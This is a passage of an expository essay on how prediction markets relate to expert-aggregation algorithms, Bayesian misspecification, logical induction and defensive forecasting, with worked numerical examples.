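Replacing qᵢ with −Lᵢ and 1/b with η turns Hanson's price formula into Hedge's weight formula. Chen and Vaughan build their result on this substitution. The outcomes correspond to experts and the trades to losses, so buying yes raises the price of yes just as a good round raises an expert's weight. In a Kelly market, by contrast, the traders are the experts and events determine their losses.

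| | Market of Kelly bettors | Hanson's market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Traders | Possible outcomes |
| Weights | Traders' wealth | Outcomes' prices |
| Weights change when | An event settles | Someone trades |
| Guarantee | The price's log loss stays within ln(1/wᵢ) of trader i's | The operator loses at most b ln N |

Chen and Vaughan prove Hedge's regret bound by combining the limit on the operator's loss with a limit on how fast trades can move prices. Raising b increases the possible loss and steadies the prices in the same proportion, so b cancels and leaves a bound of 2√(T ln N). *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) had already derived the limit on the operator's loss from the regret bound. The correspondence extends beyond the logarithmic scoring rule. Replacing it with a quadratic rule turns the market maker into online gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts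 the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

Chen and Vaughan suggest that this link may help explain why such markets forecast well, since the market maker treats trades as training data. The link gives this explanation only limited support, because the guarantee holds for any sequence of trades, including trades by people who know nothing. Unlike the Kelly result, the guarantee does not bound the price's log loss relative to the best-informed trader's. *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents* (Chakraborty and Das, 2015) brings the two results closer by showing that when traders dislike risk, Hanson-style markets pool their opinions, and the market maker can be viewed as a Bayesian learner even if the traders never change their minds.

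### Whether accurate traders end up with the money

The Kelly market learns because money flows to accurate traders. Economists call the general claim the market selection hypothesis, and in the 1950s Milton Friedman and others used it to argue that markets eliminate irrational behaviour. Armen Alchian was more careful. In 1950 he compared the process to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Selection favours the best of the traders who take part, however good or bad they are, just as a regret bound compares an algorithm only with the experts in its pool.

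Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that the hypothesis holds in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event, if traders are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain why. Suppose A is certain that 80% of all future answers will be yes, and B is certain that 40% will be. Each thinks the long-run future the other expects is impossible, so each sells all their claims on wealth in that future. If one of them is right, that trader ends up with all the wealth. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, as long as the economy's total resources stay within bounds. Patience does, so a trader with slightly wrong beliefs can outlast an accurate one who spends faster. Among Bayesians whose prior includes the truth, those with fewer parameters to learn have an advantage.

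In incomplete markets some of these trades are unavailable, and the hypothesis can fail. Over-optimistic traders may bid up an asset until accurate traders prefer to spend now and save little. This is sensible at those prices, but it shrinks their share of wealth until it is negligible. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that selection can also fail when consumption grows too quickly or when patience and beliefs are correlated.

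Fractional Kelly bettors do not plan their saving, so the finding that risk attitudes are irrelevant does not carry over to them. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations of two traders who estimated an event's probability at 0.3 and 0.8 when the true probability was 0.6. Each market ran for 100,000 rounds and was repeated 1,000 times. With full Kelly betting, the trader who believed 0.8 took all the money and the price went to 0.8. When both staked a hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survived and the price averaged close to 0.6. However, *Far from the madding crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019) shows that, except in special cases, fractional Kelly prices do not converge to the true probabilities, even on average.

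These failures involve markets in which nobody is right or traders also decide how much to save. Forecasts are much more reliable in a betting pool where one agent is always correct. Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin (2024), in *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets*, study a pool that divides all the money staked in each round among those who backed the outcome, in proportion to their bets. The market forecast is the share of the money on each outcome. If one agent always forecasts correctly and keeps betting at least some fixed fraction of its wealth, the market forecast converges to the true probabilities, even if these change from round to round. The other agents can follow any strategy, rational or not.

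The agent's forecasts can be slightly wrong if the errors shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum. Errors of 1/t in round t qualify, but errors of 1/√t do not. The proof also assumes that no outcome's true probability falls below some fixed minimum. Badulina and colleagues claim that the market can find the correct forecasts without anyone knowing which agent makes them, not that it beats its best agent.

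In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) argues that less rational traders may survive indefinitely. In the model, a share x of traders are disciplined and the rest are heuristic traders, who follow emotion or trends. In the main numerical example, the disciplined traders' growth rate is 1 + (1 − x) − 0.4, where 1 − x is their profit from others' mistakes and 0.4 is the cost of discipline. The heuristic traders' growth rate is 1 + 0.6x, where 0.6x is their benefit from disciplined traders supplying liquidity and keeping prices sensible. The rates are equal at x = 0.375, and the market moves to that mixture from any other.

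Zhang suggests that AI-based trading lowers the cost of discipline. Cutting that cost from 0.4 to zero would raise the disciplined share to 0.625, which still leaves many heuristic traders. If each type instead made conditions worse for the other, the mixture would become a tipping point and one type would take over. These results depend mostly on the assumption that heuristic traders benefit from disciplined ones, since the model has no prices and Zhang does not test it on data. In the Kelly market, where every gain is someone else's loss, the two groups could not both grow in this way.

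### Why traders who learn from prices may stop trading

So far most of the traders have ignored the information in other people's bets, which is odd for a rational trader. If B offers to sell A a share at 0.6, the offer is evidence that B knows something A does not, and A's willingness to buy is evidence for B too. Suppose they began with the same prior, differ only in their private evidence, and know that they are both rational. Then, by the no-trade theorem, there is no price at which both expect to gain once each has allowed for the other's willingness to bet, because the bet only moves money between them.

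A theory in which trading produces the price has trouble when every trader defers to the market. In the fractional Kelly formula, a trader who defers completely has λ = 0, and if everyone does so, the formula gives 0/0. No money moves either, so the market stops learning. The Kelly market avoids this because A and B have no common prior and will bet against each other for as long as both have money. A designer can get the same effect by using simple programs as traders and not letting them revise their forecasts in response to the price. Hanson's market maker also gives informed traders a reason to trade, because the operator may lose up to b ln N and they can profit together at the operator's expense. People also keep betting when, in theory, they should defer. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports forecasting contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the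 participants.

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) ask whether limits on computing could cause trade between AI agents who have the same beliefs. In their model, two players of a simple game each commit to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats, and the length of the repeating cycle measures computing power. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both cycles have length 100, whichever player is losing could win every round by switching to a cycle that fits the opponent's move for move, so no pair of cycles is stable. With lengths 100 and 101, every position in one cycle meets every position in the other equally often, so only each player's proportion of heads matters, and playing heads about half the time is nearly stable.

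Li and Deng prove that as computing power grows, players with slightly different amounts can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game, while players with identical amounts may fail to in some. If players can use less power than they have, matching pennies has no equilibrium. Li and Deng interpret equilibrium as no trade and its absence as trade, so they conclude that equal computing power, rather than different beliefs, can drive trade. That conclusion depends on their interpretation, though the mathematics does not. The model has no price, nobody buys or sells a claim, and neither player has private evidence that a bet could reveal. The result is better evidence that evenly matched programs may never settle on a strategy than that they would trade with each other.

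## When every expert is wrong or silent on part of the question

An algorithm can have low regret and still forecast badly if even the best expert is poor. Suppose each event is a fair coin toss. One expert always gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other always gives it 0.1. On each toss, one expert has a log loss of 0.105 and the other has a log loss of 2.303, so each averages about 1.204. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.693.

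A Bayesian mixture that gives the two experts equal weight makes a first forecast of 0.5, which is exactly right. But if the first toss is heads, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 and the forecast rises to 0.82. After any number of tosses, the odds between the experts are 9 raised to the power of heads minus tails. After 10,000 tosses the two counts differ by about 80 on average, so the mixture usually puts almost all its weight on one expert, and which one it is depends on chance.

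The expert with the better record over those 10,000 tosses loses about 11,950 on average. The mixture loses at most 0.69 more than that expert. It can't lose less, because the probability it gives the whole sequence is an average of the experts' probabilities and can't exceed the larger one. The constant forecast, which ignores both experts, loses 6,931, so the mixture does about 5,000 worse than that even though it has almost no regret. A market of two Kelly bettors with the experts' beliefs would have the same loss as the mixture.

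Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse the same coin with experts at 0.8 and 0.2. They find that after any number of tosses n, there is at least a 32% chance that the less favoured expert's weight is down to roughly 2^(−√n/2), or about one in a thousand after 400 tosses. They mention a conjecture that the same effect explains overconfident Bayesian conclusions about evolutionary trees.

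### The nearest hypothesis

With a fair coin the two experts are equally bad. When one is better than the rest on average, a mixture of finitely many hypotheses settles on it. The measure of "better" is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the truth to the hypothesis. If the true chance of a yes is q and the hypothesis gives it p, this is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

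the hypothesis's average log loss minus the average loss of someone who knows q.

In the running example, A gives yes a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.4. If the true chance is 0.6, the divergence is 0.105 for A and 0.081 for B, so B ends up with all the weight. The mixture's first forecast of 0.6 was correct, but learning gradually moves it to 0.4.

Misspecification also slows learning. With experts at 0.2 and 0.8 and a true chance of 0.6, the mixture still has about a 10% chance of not favouring 0.8, the nearer expert, after 50 rounds. If the true chance were 0.8, that probability would be below one in 10,000.

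With a large enough list of hypotheses, the mixture may not settle on the one nearest the truth in any reasonable time. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this in simulations of linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Their mixture contained models with up to 50 inputs, of which only four mattered. Each model assumed the same amount of noise at every data point. In the simulated data, about half the points were exactly at zero with no noise, and the others were noisier to compensate. The four-input model still contained the correct prediction rule and was nearest to the truth in relative entropy.

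Standard Bayesian updating nevertheless shifted its weight to models with many irrelevant inputs. For about the first 100 observations, its squared error was around three times that of the best model. With 100 inputs available, it took longer to recover, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many it never would. When they removed the misspecification, the same method performed very well.

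Oddly, the cause was that the mixture did too well by log loss. Averaging many wrong models made its forecast very narrow at the noiseless points, and the gain there outweighed the extra loss elsewhere. After about 90 observations, its total log loss was more than 30 below that of the four-input model. A Bayesian who believes the prior should give such a lead a probability of less than e⁻³⁰. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It does not contradict the bound in hindsight, since a model that is worse on average can fit a particular run of data better.

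### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is to weaken the effect of the data. The weight of hypothesis i after a yes becomes proportional to

wᵢ × pᵢ^η,

with a learning rate η below the 1 of Bayes' rule.

The right η depends on the unknown truth, so their method, SafeBayes, estimates it from the data. For each candidate η, it computes the total loss the forecaster would have had by drawing one hypothesis at random from the current weights each round, instead of averaging them all. Such a forecaster gains nothing from blending bad hypotheses, so rates score better when they put the weight on hypotheses that are good individually. In a version of the problem with polynomial curves, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion gave a rate close to 1, which did not help.

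SafeBayes is a remedy for squared error and for overconfidence about one's own accuracy. Grünwald and van Ommen think anyone who cares only about log loss should keep standard Bayes. In the supplement to the version published in 2017, they add that SafeBayes cannot handle every misspecification problem.

A fixed lower rate does not solve the fair coin problem either. With η = 0.1 and a lead of 80 heads, the odds between the 0.9 and 0.1 experts are still 9⁸, or 43 million to one. The rate would have to keep falling as the tosses went on. The weights return to one half each whenever heads and tails are level, which happens about 80 times in 10,000 tosses. A Bayesian who trusts the list of hypotheses, however, expects to become certain early and stay certain. Grünwald and van Ommen treat repeated losses of certainty as evidence that something is wrong with the list.

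### When a cautious market beats its members

A market of fractional Kelly bettors handles the coin much better. If the 0.9 and 0.1 bettors each stake a tenth of the full Kelly amount, each in effect bets on a forecast that is nine tenths market price and one tenth their own opinion. If the 0.9 bettor held nearly all the money, the price would be close to 0.9 and the other bettor would be betting on about 0.82. For a fair coin, 0.82 is a better forecast than 0.9, so on average money flows back to the poorer bettor. The reverse happens when the price is near 0.1. The price therefore stays around 0.5, and its average loss is about 0.71 per toss, compared with 1.204 for either bettor's own opinion. With full Kelly betting, the poorer bettor would bet on 0.1, which is no better than 0.9, so the price would have no tendency to return to 0.5.

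The argument holds only if the true chance lies between the bettors' beliefs and the stakes are small enough that each compromise improves on the price. If both beliefs are too high, the bettor with the lower one eventually takes all the money, and smaller stakes only delay this.

### Switching between experts

Sometimes every expert is wrong over the whole series, but one of them is right at any given time. Suppose yes has a 90% chance for 500 rounds and a 10% chance for the next 500, and that one expert always forecasts 90% and another always forecasts 10%. After the first 500 rounds, the 90% expert leads by odds of about 9⁴⁰⁰ to 1, and the mixture takes almost the entire second half to undo that lead.

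The fixed share algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, adds a second step to Bayes' rule. After a yes, with N experts, it computes

vᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / p

and then

new wᵢ = (1 − α)vᵢ + α/N.

The second line divides a small fraction α of the total weight equally among the experts. With two experts and α = 0.01, neither weight can fall below 0.005. Three noes in a row then raise the 0.1 expert's weight from that minimum to 0.80.

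Fixed share is close to a Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses are whole schedules, such as "expert 3 until round 200, then expert 7". *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, 2012) gives the regret of such a mixture against the best schedule with k segments over T rounds. With N experts, it is k ln N plus the logarithm of the number of ways to place the switches. For ten experts, 1,000 rounds and two switches, this comes to 20, compared with 2.3 for matching the best single expert. There are about 500 million such schedules, but fixed share gets nearly the same guarantee while storing only ten weights.

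A related algorithm, Mixing Past Posteriors, mixes some of all its earlier weights into the current ones, instead of only the starting weights. An expert that did well long ago keeps slightly more weight than one that never did, so the forecaster can return to it quickly. This helps when a few experts out of a large pool keep taking turns as the best. Running Bayes' rule over all such schedules is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Mixing Past Posteriors is efficient, but nobody had a Bayesian interpretation of it for over a decade, until Koolen and colleagues found one by using experts that sometimes abstain.

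### Experts that abstain

An expert may have nothing to offer on some questions, because it is a specialist or takes too long to run. Freund and colleagues gave a rule for such experts in 1997. The forecast is the weighted average of those who speak:

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with both sums over the active experts only.

If the answer is yes, each active expert's weight wᵢ becomes wᵢpᵢ / p, where pᵢ is that expert's probability of yes and p is the combined forecast. Experts who abstain keep their old weights. Suppose A has weight 0.5 and forecasts 0.8, B has weight 0.3 and forecasts 0.4, and a third expert with weight 0.2 abstains. The combined forecast is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.65. After a yes, A's weight is about 0.615 and B's is about 0.185, which still add up to 0.8.

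In the Bayesian interpretation, an abstaining expert is assumed to agree with the combined forecast. The combined forecast then depends on itself, but the equation has exactly one solution, the average over the active experts. Bayes' rule then gives the update above. In a market, an abstaining expert corresponds to a Kelly bettor who agrees with the price.

The regret bound now counts only the rounds in which expert i makes a prediction. Over those rounds, the forecaster's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the expert's starting weight.

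Koolen and colleagues split each schedule into parts, one for each expert in it, and each part abstains whenever the schedule uses another expert. A mixture of these parts needs only a small update per expert each round. Its loss bound counts every switch twice, because one part has to stop predicting and another has to start, and the mixture does not coordinate them. The looser bound is worth accepting when the pool is large and the same few experts return often.

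### Models that leave some things open

An expert can skip a question by abstaining, but some knowledge constrains an answer without settling it. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) covers both cases. For example, in a sequence of bits numbered from one, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits could be anything.

A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for the odd bits as well, so a mixture can stop using a rule that is always true because the hypothesis containing it makes an unrelated mistake about the odd bits. Suppose the odd bits are 1 with a chance of 90%. One hypothesis contains the copying rule and treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. It loses 0.693 per pair of bits. Another ignores the rule and gives every bit a 90% chance of being 1. It loses 0.650 per pair, so a mixture of the two eventually puts nearly all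 its weight on the hypothesis without the copying rule.

Kosoy represents an incomplete model as a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of its members is also in the set. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution under which each even-numbered bit matches the bit before it with certainty.

Gamblers then bet against the forecaster. Each gambler sees the past bits and forecasts, and its bet may depend continuously on the current forecast. The payoff is the bet's value on the actual sequence minus its expected value under the forecast, so every bet has an expected payoff of zero under the forecast. A gambler exploits the forecaster if it makes unlimited profits at limited risk, and the forecaster dominates a gambler that cannot exploit it. Kosoy adapted this test from logical induction.

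Kosoy proves that for any list of gamblers, even an infinite one, some forecaster dominates them all. The proof begins with a single bet. If a gambler buys shares in "yes" at prices below 0.7 and sells them at prices above it, the gambler makes no trade at exactly 0.7. A fixed-point theorem shows that for every bet that varies continuously with the price, there is a forecast at which the bet cannot win. Kosoy then gives each gambler a budget, scales down their bets so that their combined losses are limited, and sets the forecast so that the group as a whole cannot profit. No single gambler can then gain without limit, because the others' combined losses are limited.

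The remaining step is to choose gamblers who profit when forecasts violate a model. Whenever a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some bet has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. With the copying rule, for example, if the forecaster gives "the next even bit will match" a probability of 0.95, the gambler buys a share at 0.95 and gains 0.05 when the bit matches. Since the gambler's total gain has to stay bounded, the forecaster's probability of a match must approach 1.

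The theorem states that if the true process satisfies any incomplete model on the list, the forecasts converge to that model with probability one. If it satisfies several, the forecasts converge to all of them. The result holds even if an adversary who has seen the forecasts chooses the odd bits. For the copying rule, it applies to matches any fixed number of steps ahead as well as the next one.

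If the only goal were to predict the next bit, abstaining experts could handle the copying rule too. They would have more difficulty with a model in which the next of four symbols is odd-numbered, or one in which each of three outcomes always has a probability of at least 0.1. The second model fits any process observed through a sensor that reports a random value 30% of the time. Kosoy proves only that the forecaster exists. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy leaves aside how much computation the forecaster would need.

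### Letting the question choose the expert

The weights so far depend on the past and on which experts make a prediction. In a mixture of experts, a design that many large language models use, they also depend on the question. A gating function gives expert i the weight Gᵢ(x) for input x, and is trained together with the experts. This can greatly reduce the loss. Suppose yes has a 90% chance in odd-numbered rounds and a 10% chance in even-numbered ones, and two experts always predict 0.9 and 0.1. No fixed weighting of the two can average a loss below 0.693, but a gate that uses the round number to pick the right expert averages 0.325.

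In *Peirce in the Machine*, Rushing (2025) argues that this explains why gated mixtures often predict better than Bayesian averages, despite the theorems that favour averages. Rushing measures a model's capacity by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points for which the model can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling. A single cut on a line can label two points in any way, but it cannot label three points yes, no, yes. Rushing proves that if a gate assigns each part of the line to one of n experts, each from a class with dimension m, the combination has a dimension of at least nm. The proof assumes that the class still contains each expert after it is slid along the line, which lets the gate give each expert its own m points.

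This does not show that gating does better than a fixed weighting, because Rushing's upper limit for a fixed weighting of n experts is also about nm, apart from logarithmic factors. The case for gating is clearest where averaging adds nothing. For example, a weighted average of straight lines is another straight line, but a gate can join pieces of several lines into a bent one.

Rushing's first experiment used noisy data from polynomials of degree one to five. Mixtures of two, three or four linear regressions matched or beat a Bayesian average over linear regressions on new data, and the gap was widest for the larger mixtures on higher-degree polynomials. The second experiment asked whether points in a plane lay above or below a polynomial curve. All the models combined logistic regressions, which separate points with a straight boundary. When the curve was a straight line, the gated and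 Bayesian models did about equally well. As the degree rose, the Bayesian models' accuracy fell to modestly above chance. The gated models mostly kept their accuracy, though the one with two experts lost some.

Neither experiment included a Bayesian average over gated models, so the results reflect a poor list of hypotheses more than any fault in Bayes' rule. Rushing concedes that the advantage would probably disappear if the Bayesian had the right kind of models.

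### The Bayesian reply and its cost

A Bayesian can handle nearly every example here as Massari's cautious market does, by adding the missing combination of experts to the list of hypotheses. For the fair coin, the Bayesian could replace the two experts with 101 fixed weightings of them, in steps of 0.01. This raises the regret bound from 0.69 to 4.6 but lowers the loss by 0.51 per toss, which offsets the increase in fewer than ten tosses. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) treats the ordinary mixture as a prior over sequences of experts that puts all its weight on sequences that never switch. Other priors produce algorithms that switch between experts or use a fixed average of them in every round.

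The reply is mathematically correct, and it is good advice for small problems. The added regret is usually modest because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since shortcuts such as fixed share exist only for some priors. Flexible hypotheses can also fit noise, and Rushing leaves open how much this harms gated mixtures.

It is also hard to know when the list is rich enough. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, learning as fast as with a correct model generally requires a list that contains every mixture of its members. For ordinary regression, that would mean allowing noise that is a mixture of any number of bell curves, which they consider impractical. Kosoy raises a more basic difficulty for a reasoner with limited computing time. A forecaster always needs more computation than the hypotheses it runs, so its list cannot include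 a complete description of a world more complex than the forecaster. It may still be able to learn a partial pattern, such as that every second bit is a copy.

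## How a market of traders assigns probabilities to mathematical claims

Someone who can neither prove nor refute a mathematical claim still knows that the claim and its denial cannot both be true. Mathematics is full of such partial patterns, and logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, uses them to put a price on every sentence of a formal language. Traders bet on the sentences, and a trader who knows only one pattern can profit whenever prices violate it.

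The sentences can be about numbers, computer programs or the market's own prices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using these prices in game theory. Some simple programs cooperate with another program only after finding a proof that it will cooperate with them. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before it has a proof, and it could use the price of "this program will cooperate" as a probability.

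### Theorems, worlds and traders

On each trading day, a deductive process releases a finite list of proved sentences that includes all the earlier lists. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem provable in at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a formal theory of the whole numbers. The aim is to price sentences well long before they appear on a list.

A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contradict the axioms in a way the deductive process has not yet found. Until the process settles the 87,653rd digit of pi, for example, the digit is a 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others. This use of plausible worlds is close to the philosophers' repair of the Dutch book argument, except that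 the traders' bets determine the probabilities of open claims.

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a formula that turns prices into orders. The formula can combine today's prices and all earlier ones by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a restricted kind of division. These operations are continuous, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in an order. The program must write the formula in time polynomial in n, which lets its computing time grow from day to day but not double every day.

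We value a trader's cash and shares in each plausible world, counting a share as 1 if its sentence is true there and 0 if not. The trader exploits the market if this value has a fixed lower limit across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's value is lowest on day 9, at −4.5, in worlds where the sentence is false. From day 10 on, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 0.5 a day without limit. No polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices in this way.

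A trader can sometimes profit without a view on whether a sentence is true. If a share of a sentence costs 0.3 and a share of its negation costs 0.5, the trader can buy both for 0.8. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth 1 and the trader gains 0.2, whether or not anyone ever proves either sentence. To keep its orders continuous, the trader could buy a number of pairs equal to the gap between the total price and 1. It would buy 0.2 pairs here, for a gain of 0.04, and none when the prices add up to 1. If the gap stayed the same forever, the trader would exploit the market.

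The deductive process creates more opportunities for arbitrage as it goes on. If A costs 0.2 and B costs 0.3, ten shares of each cost 5. Once the process releases "A or B", those shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world, even if the axioms settle neither A nor B.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one from three programs, which they call Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

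Budgeter caps a trader's losses at a whole number b. Each day, it compares what the trader's order could lose in each plausible world with what remains of the budget there. Suppose the budget is 1 and the trader has already lost 0.6 in some plausible world. If today's order would lose another 1 in that world, Budgeter shrinks the order to 40% of its size. If the world is still plausible after the trade, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders, because the full-size order would have exceeded the budget. Budgeter does not change the orders of a trader whose losses never reach b. An exploiting trader's losses have a limit by definition, so they stay below b if b is large enough.

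TradingFirm adds all the traders together. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and runs each program only up to its limit. This produces a list that contains every polynomial-time trader. On day n the firm uses the first n traders, each with every possible budget, and gives trader k with budget b the weight

2^(−k−b).

The firm gives trader k with a budget of b a weight of 2^(−k−b), so trader 1 with a budget of 1 has a weight of 1/4, and trader 2 with the same budget has a weight of 1/8. The firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all traders and budgets, which is 2.

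On day n, MarketMaker takes the firm's combined formula and searches for prices at which the resulting order gains at most 2^(−n) in any world. These gains add up to less than 1 over all days.

Suppose the firm had only the two traders above, both trading one sentence at price p. Trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares and trader 2 orders 0.3 − p. After weighting, their orders cancel at p = 0.7, where trader 1 buys 0.05 shares and trader 2 sells 0.05. As in a Kelly market, the price is a weighted average of the traders' opinions. The same search also finds prices for traders that have no opinions.

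Therefore, no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices. If one could, it would still do so under some budget b. The firm holds a fixed fraction 2^(−k−b) of that trader's position, and its other holdings can lose at most 2 in total, so the firm's profits would also be unlimited. This is impossible because MarketMaker keeps those profits below 1.

The same argument limits the profit of trader k with budget b to 3 × 2^(k+b). As in a Kelly market, the limit depends on the trader's starting weight. For trader 10 with a budget of 1, the limit is 6,144. Earning 0.04 a day, as in the arbitrage example, the trader would take over 150,000 days to reach it, and the proof does not rule out prices that stay wrong for that long. A trader that reinvested its profits could force a correction much sooner.

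Accurate traders gain influence by reinvesting their profits. TradingFirm never changes its weights, but Budgeter lets a trader risk its past gains as well as its original budget. A trader that is ahead in every plausible world can therefore place larger orders and move prices further.

### Why suitable prices always exist

To show that the prices MarketMaker searches for exist, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule for adjusting prices. The rule starts with any list of prices for the sentences the firm might trade that day. To each price, it adds the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. For example, if the firm would buy 0.2 shares of a sentence priced at 0.5, the rule raises the price to 0.7.

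Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but it gives a continuous map from lists of prices to lists of prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys shares in a sentence only if the price is 1 and sells them only if the price is 0, and neither trade can make a profit in any world. The exact list may contain irrational numbers, so MarketMaker tries lists of fractions one by one until it finds one that is close enough. Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models also relies on a fixed-point theorem.

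The argument fails if a trader's orders can jump as the price changes. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 0.5", which can be written in the language of arithmetic using a technique of Kurt Gödel's. If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and a share is worth 1. Otherwise, it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader who bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would therefore gain at least 0.5 whatever price MarketMaker set. A continuous trader who buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must stop trading at some price in between, and MarketMaker can set that price.

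Suppose that each day has its own sentence, which claims that its price on that day is below 0.5. The prices of these sentences on their own days converge to 0.5. If the sentences instead claim a price below 0.8, the prices converge to 0.8. Each price ends up so close to 0.8 that whether the sentence is true depends on the price's last few digits, and a continuous trader cannot react sharply enough to differences that small. The share of these sentences that are true so far keeps returning to about 80%, so the price is also a sensible probability.

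Continuity excludes even a simple trader who buys below 0.5 and sells otherwise. But any market that prices sentences about itself needs a restriction like this, because no prices can keep that trader from exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a continuous trader to someone who can see prices only to a finite precision.

### Defensive forecasting

The idea of choosing a forecast at which an opponent whose strategy is known cannot win is older than logical induction. *Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studies a game with three players. Skeptic first announces how many shares in "yes" they will buy at each possible forecast. Forecaster then chooses the forecast p, and Reality chooses the outcome. If the number of shares Skeptic orders varies continuously with p, Forecaster can prevent Skeptic's money from ever growing, whatever Reality does.

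The proof applies the argument behind MarketMaker to a single sentence. If Skeptic's order is zero at some forecast, Forecaster chooses that forecast. Otherwise, because the order varies continuously with the forecast, Skeptic either buys at every forecast or sells at every forecast. Forecaster chooses 1 if Skeptic buys and 0 if Skeptic sells.

The result is useful because a betting strategy can represent a test of forecasts. For example, a strategy could make money if events with a forecast near 70% happen much more or much less often than 70% of the time. A forecaster who prevents that strategy from making money will pass the test. *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* states the general principle that for any law of probability that a continuous betting strategy can enforce, some way of forecasting satisfies the law perfectly.

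*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) uses defensive forecasting to derive simple algorithms for several problems, including calibration and prediction with expert advice. The expert algorithms that matched the Kelly market can therefore also be derived by requiring the forecaster to keep a bettor from making money.

A forecast can pass a test without being informative. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated if it rains on half of all days, even if all the rain falls in winter. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes a stronger test, in which forecasts must be right on average among occasions with similar circumstances and similar forecasts. The constant forecast of 50% would fail this test, but defensive forecasting can also pass it. Logical induction extends the same approach by defending against every polynomial-time trader at once.

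Defensive forecasters can also deal with opponents whose bets jump by randomizing their forecasts. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) covers this method as well as the continuous one, which it traces to Leonid Levin. In the randomized game, which *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) analyses, Forecaster announces only a distribution over forecasts and draws the actual forecast from it after the outcome is known. If Forecaster will pick 0.49 or 0.51 at random, Reality cannot make the answer yes exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Randomizing turns a sudden jump in Skeptic's bets into a gradual change. It would not help a logical inductor with a sentence about its own price, because the truth of the sentence depends on the actual price, however the market chose it.

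The two settings also differ in when questions are settled. In the basic forecasting game, Reality settles each event before the next forecast, whereas a logical inductor prices many related sentences at once, and the deductive process may settle them years later or never. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore need a fixed point for a whole list of prices, and they calculate what shares are worth in every plausible world.

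### Learning how often a digit is 7

A logical inductor can learn to give a digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even Ack(4, 4) is far too long to write out. The claim that this digit is a 7 is short, but the deductive process will take an extremely long time to settle it. If the claim were about the nth digit, a polynomial-time trader could calculate the digit by day n, and the claim's price would approach 1 or 0 accordingly.

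The theorem requires these digits to be pseudorandom, meaning that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select infinitely many of them in which the long-run frequency of 7s differs from 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this about pi without proof. If it holds, the price of the nth claim on day n converges to 0.1.

To see why, suppose the price is below 0.08 on infinitely many of these days. A trader can then start buying when the price falls below 0.09, and increase its order smoothly to the full amount at 0.08. But the claims take a long time to settle, and until they do, all the trader's shares are worthless in some plausible world, where endless buying could lead to unlimited losses. The trader therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Each day it spends a limited time checking which of its shares the deductive process has settled,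 so it may notice a settlement late, but it never counts a share as settled too soon.

The trader can keep buying forever despite this limit. If it ever stopped, all its old shares would eventually settle, and it would have room to buy again the next time the price fell below 0.08.

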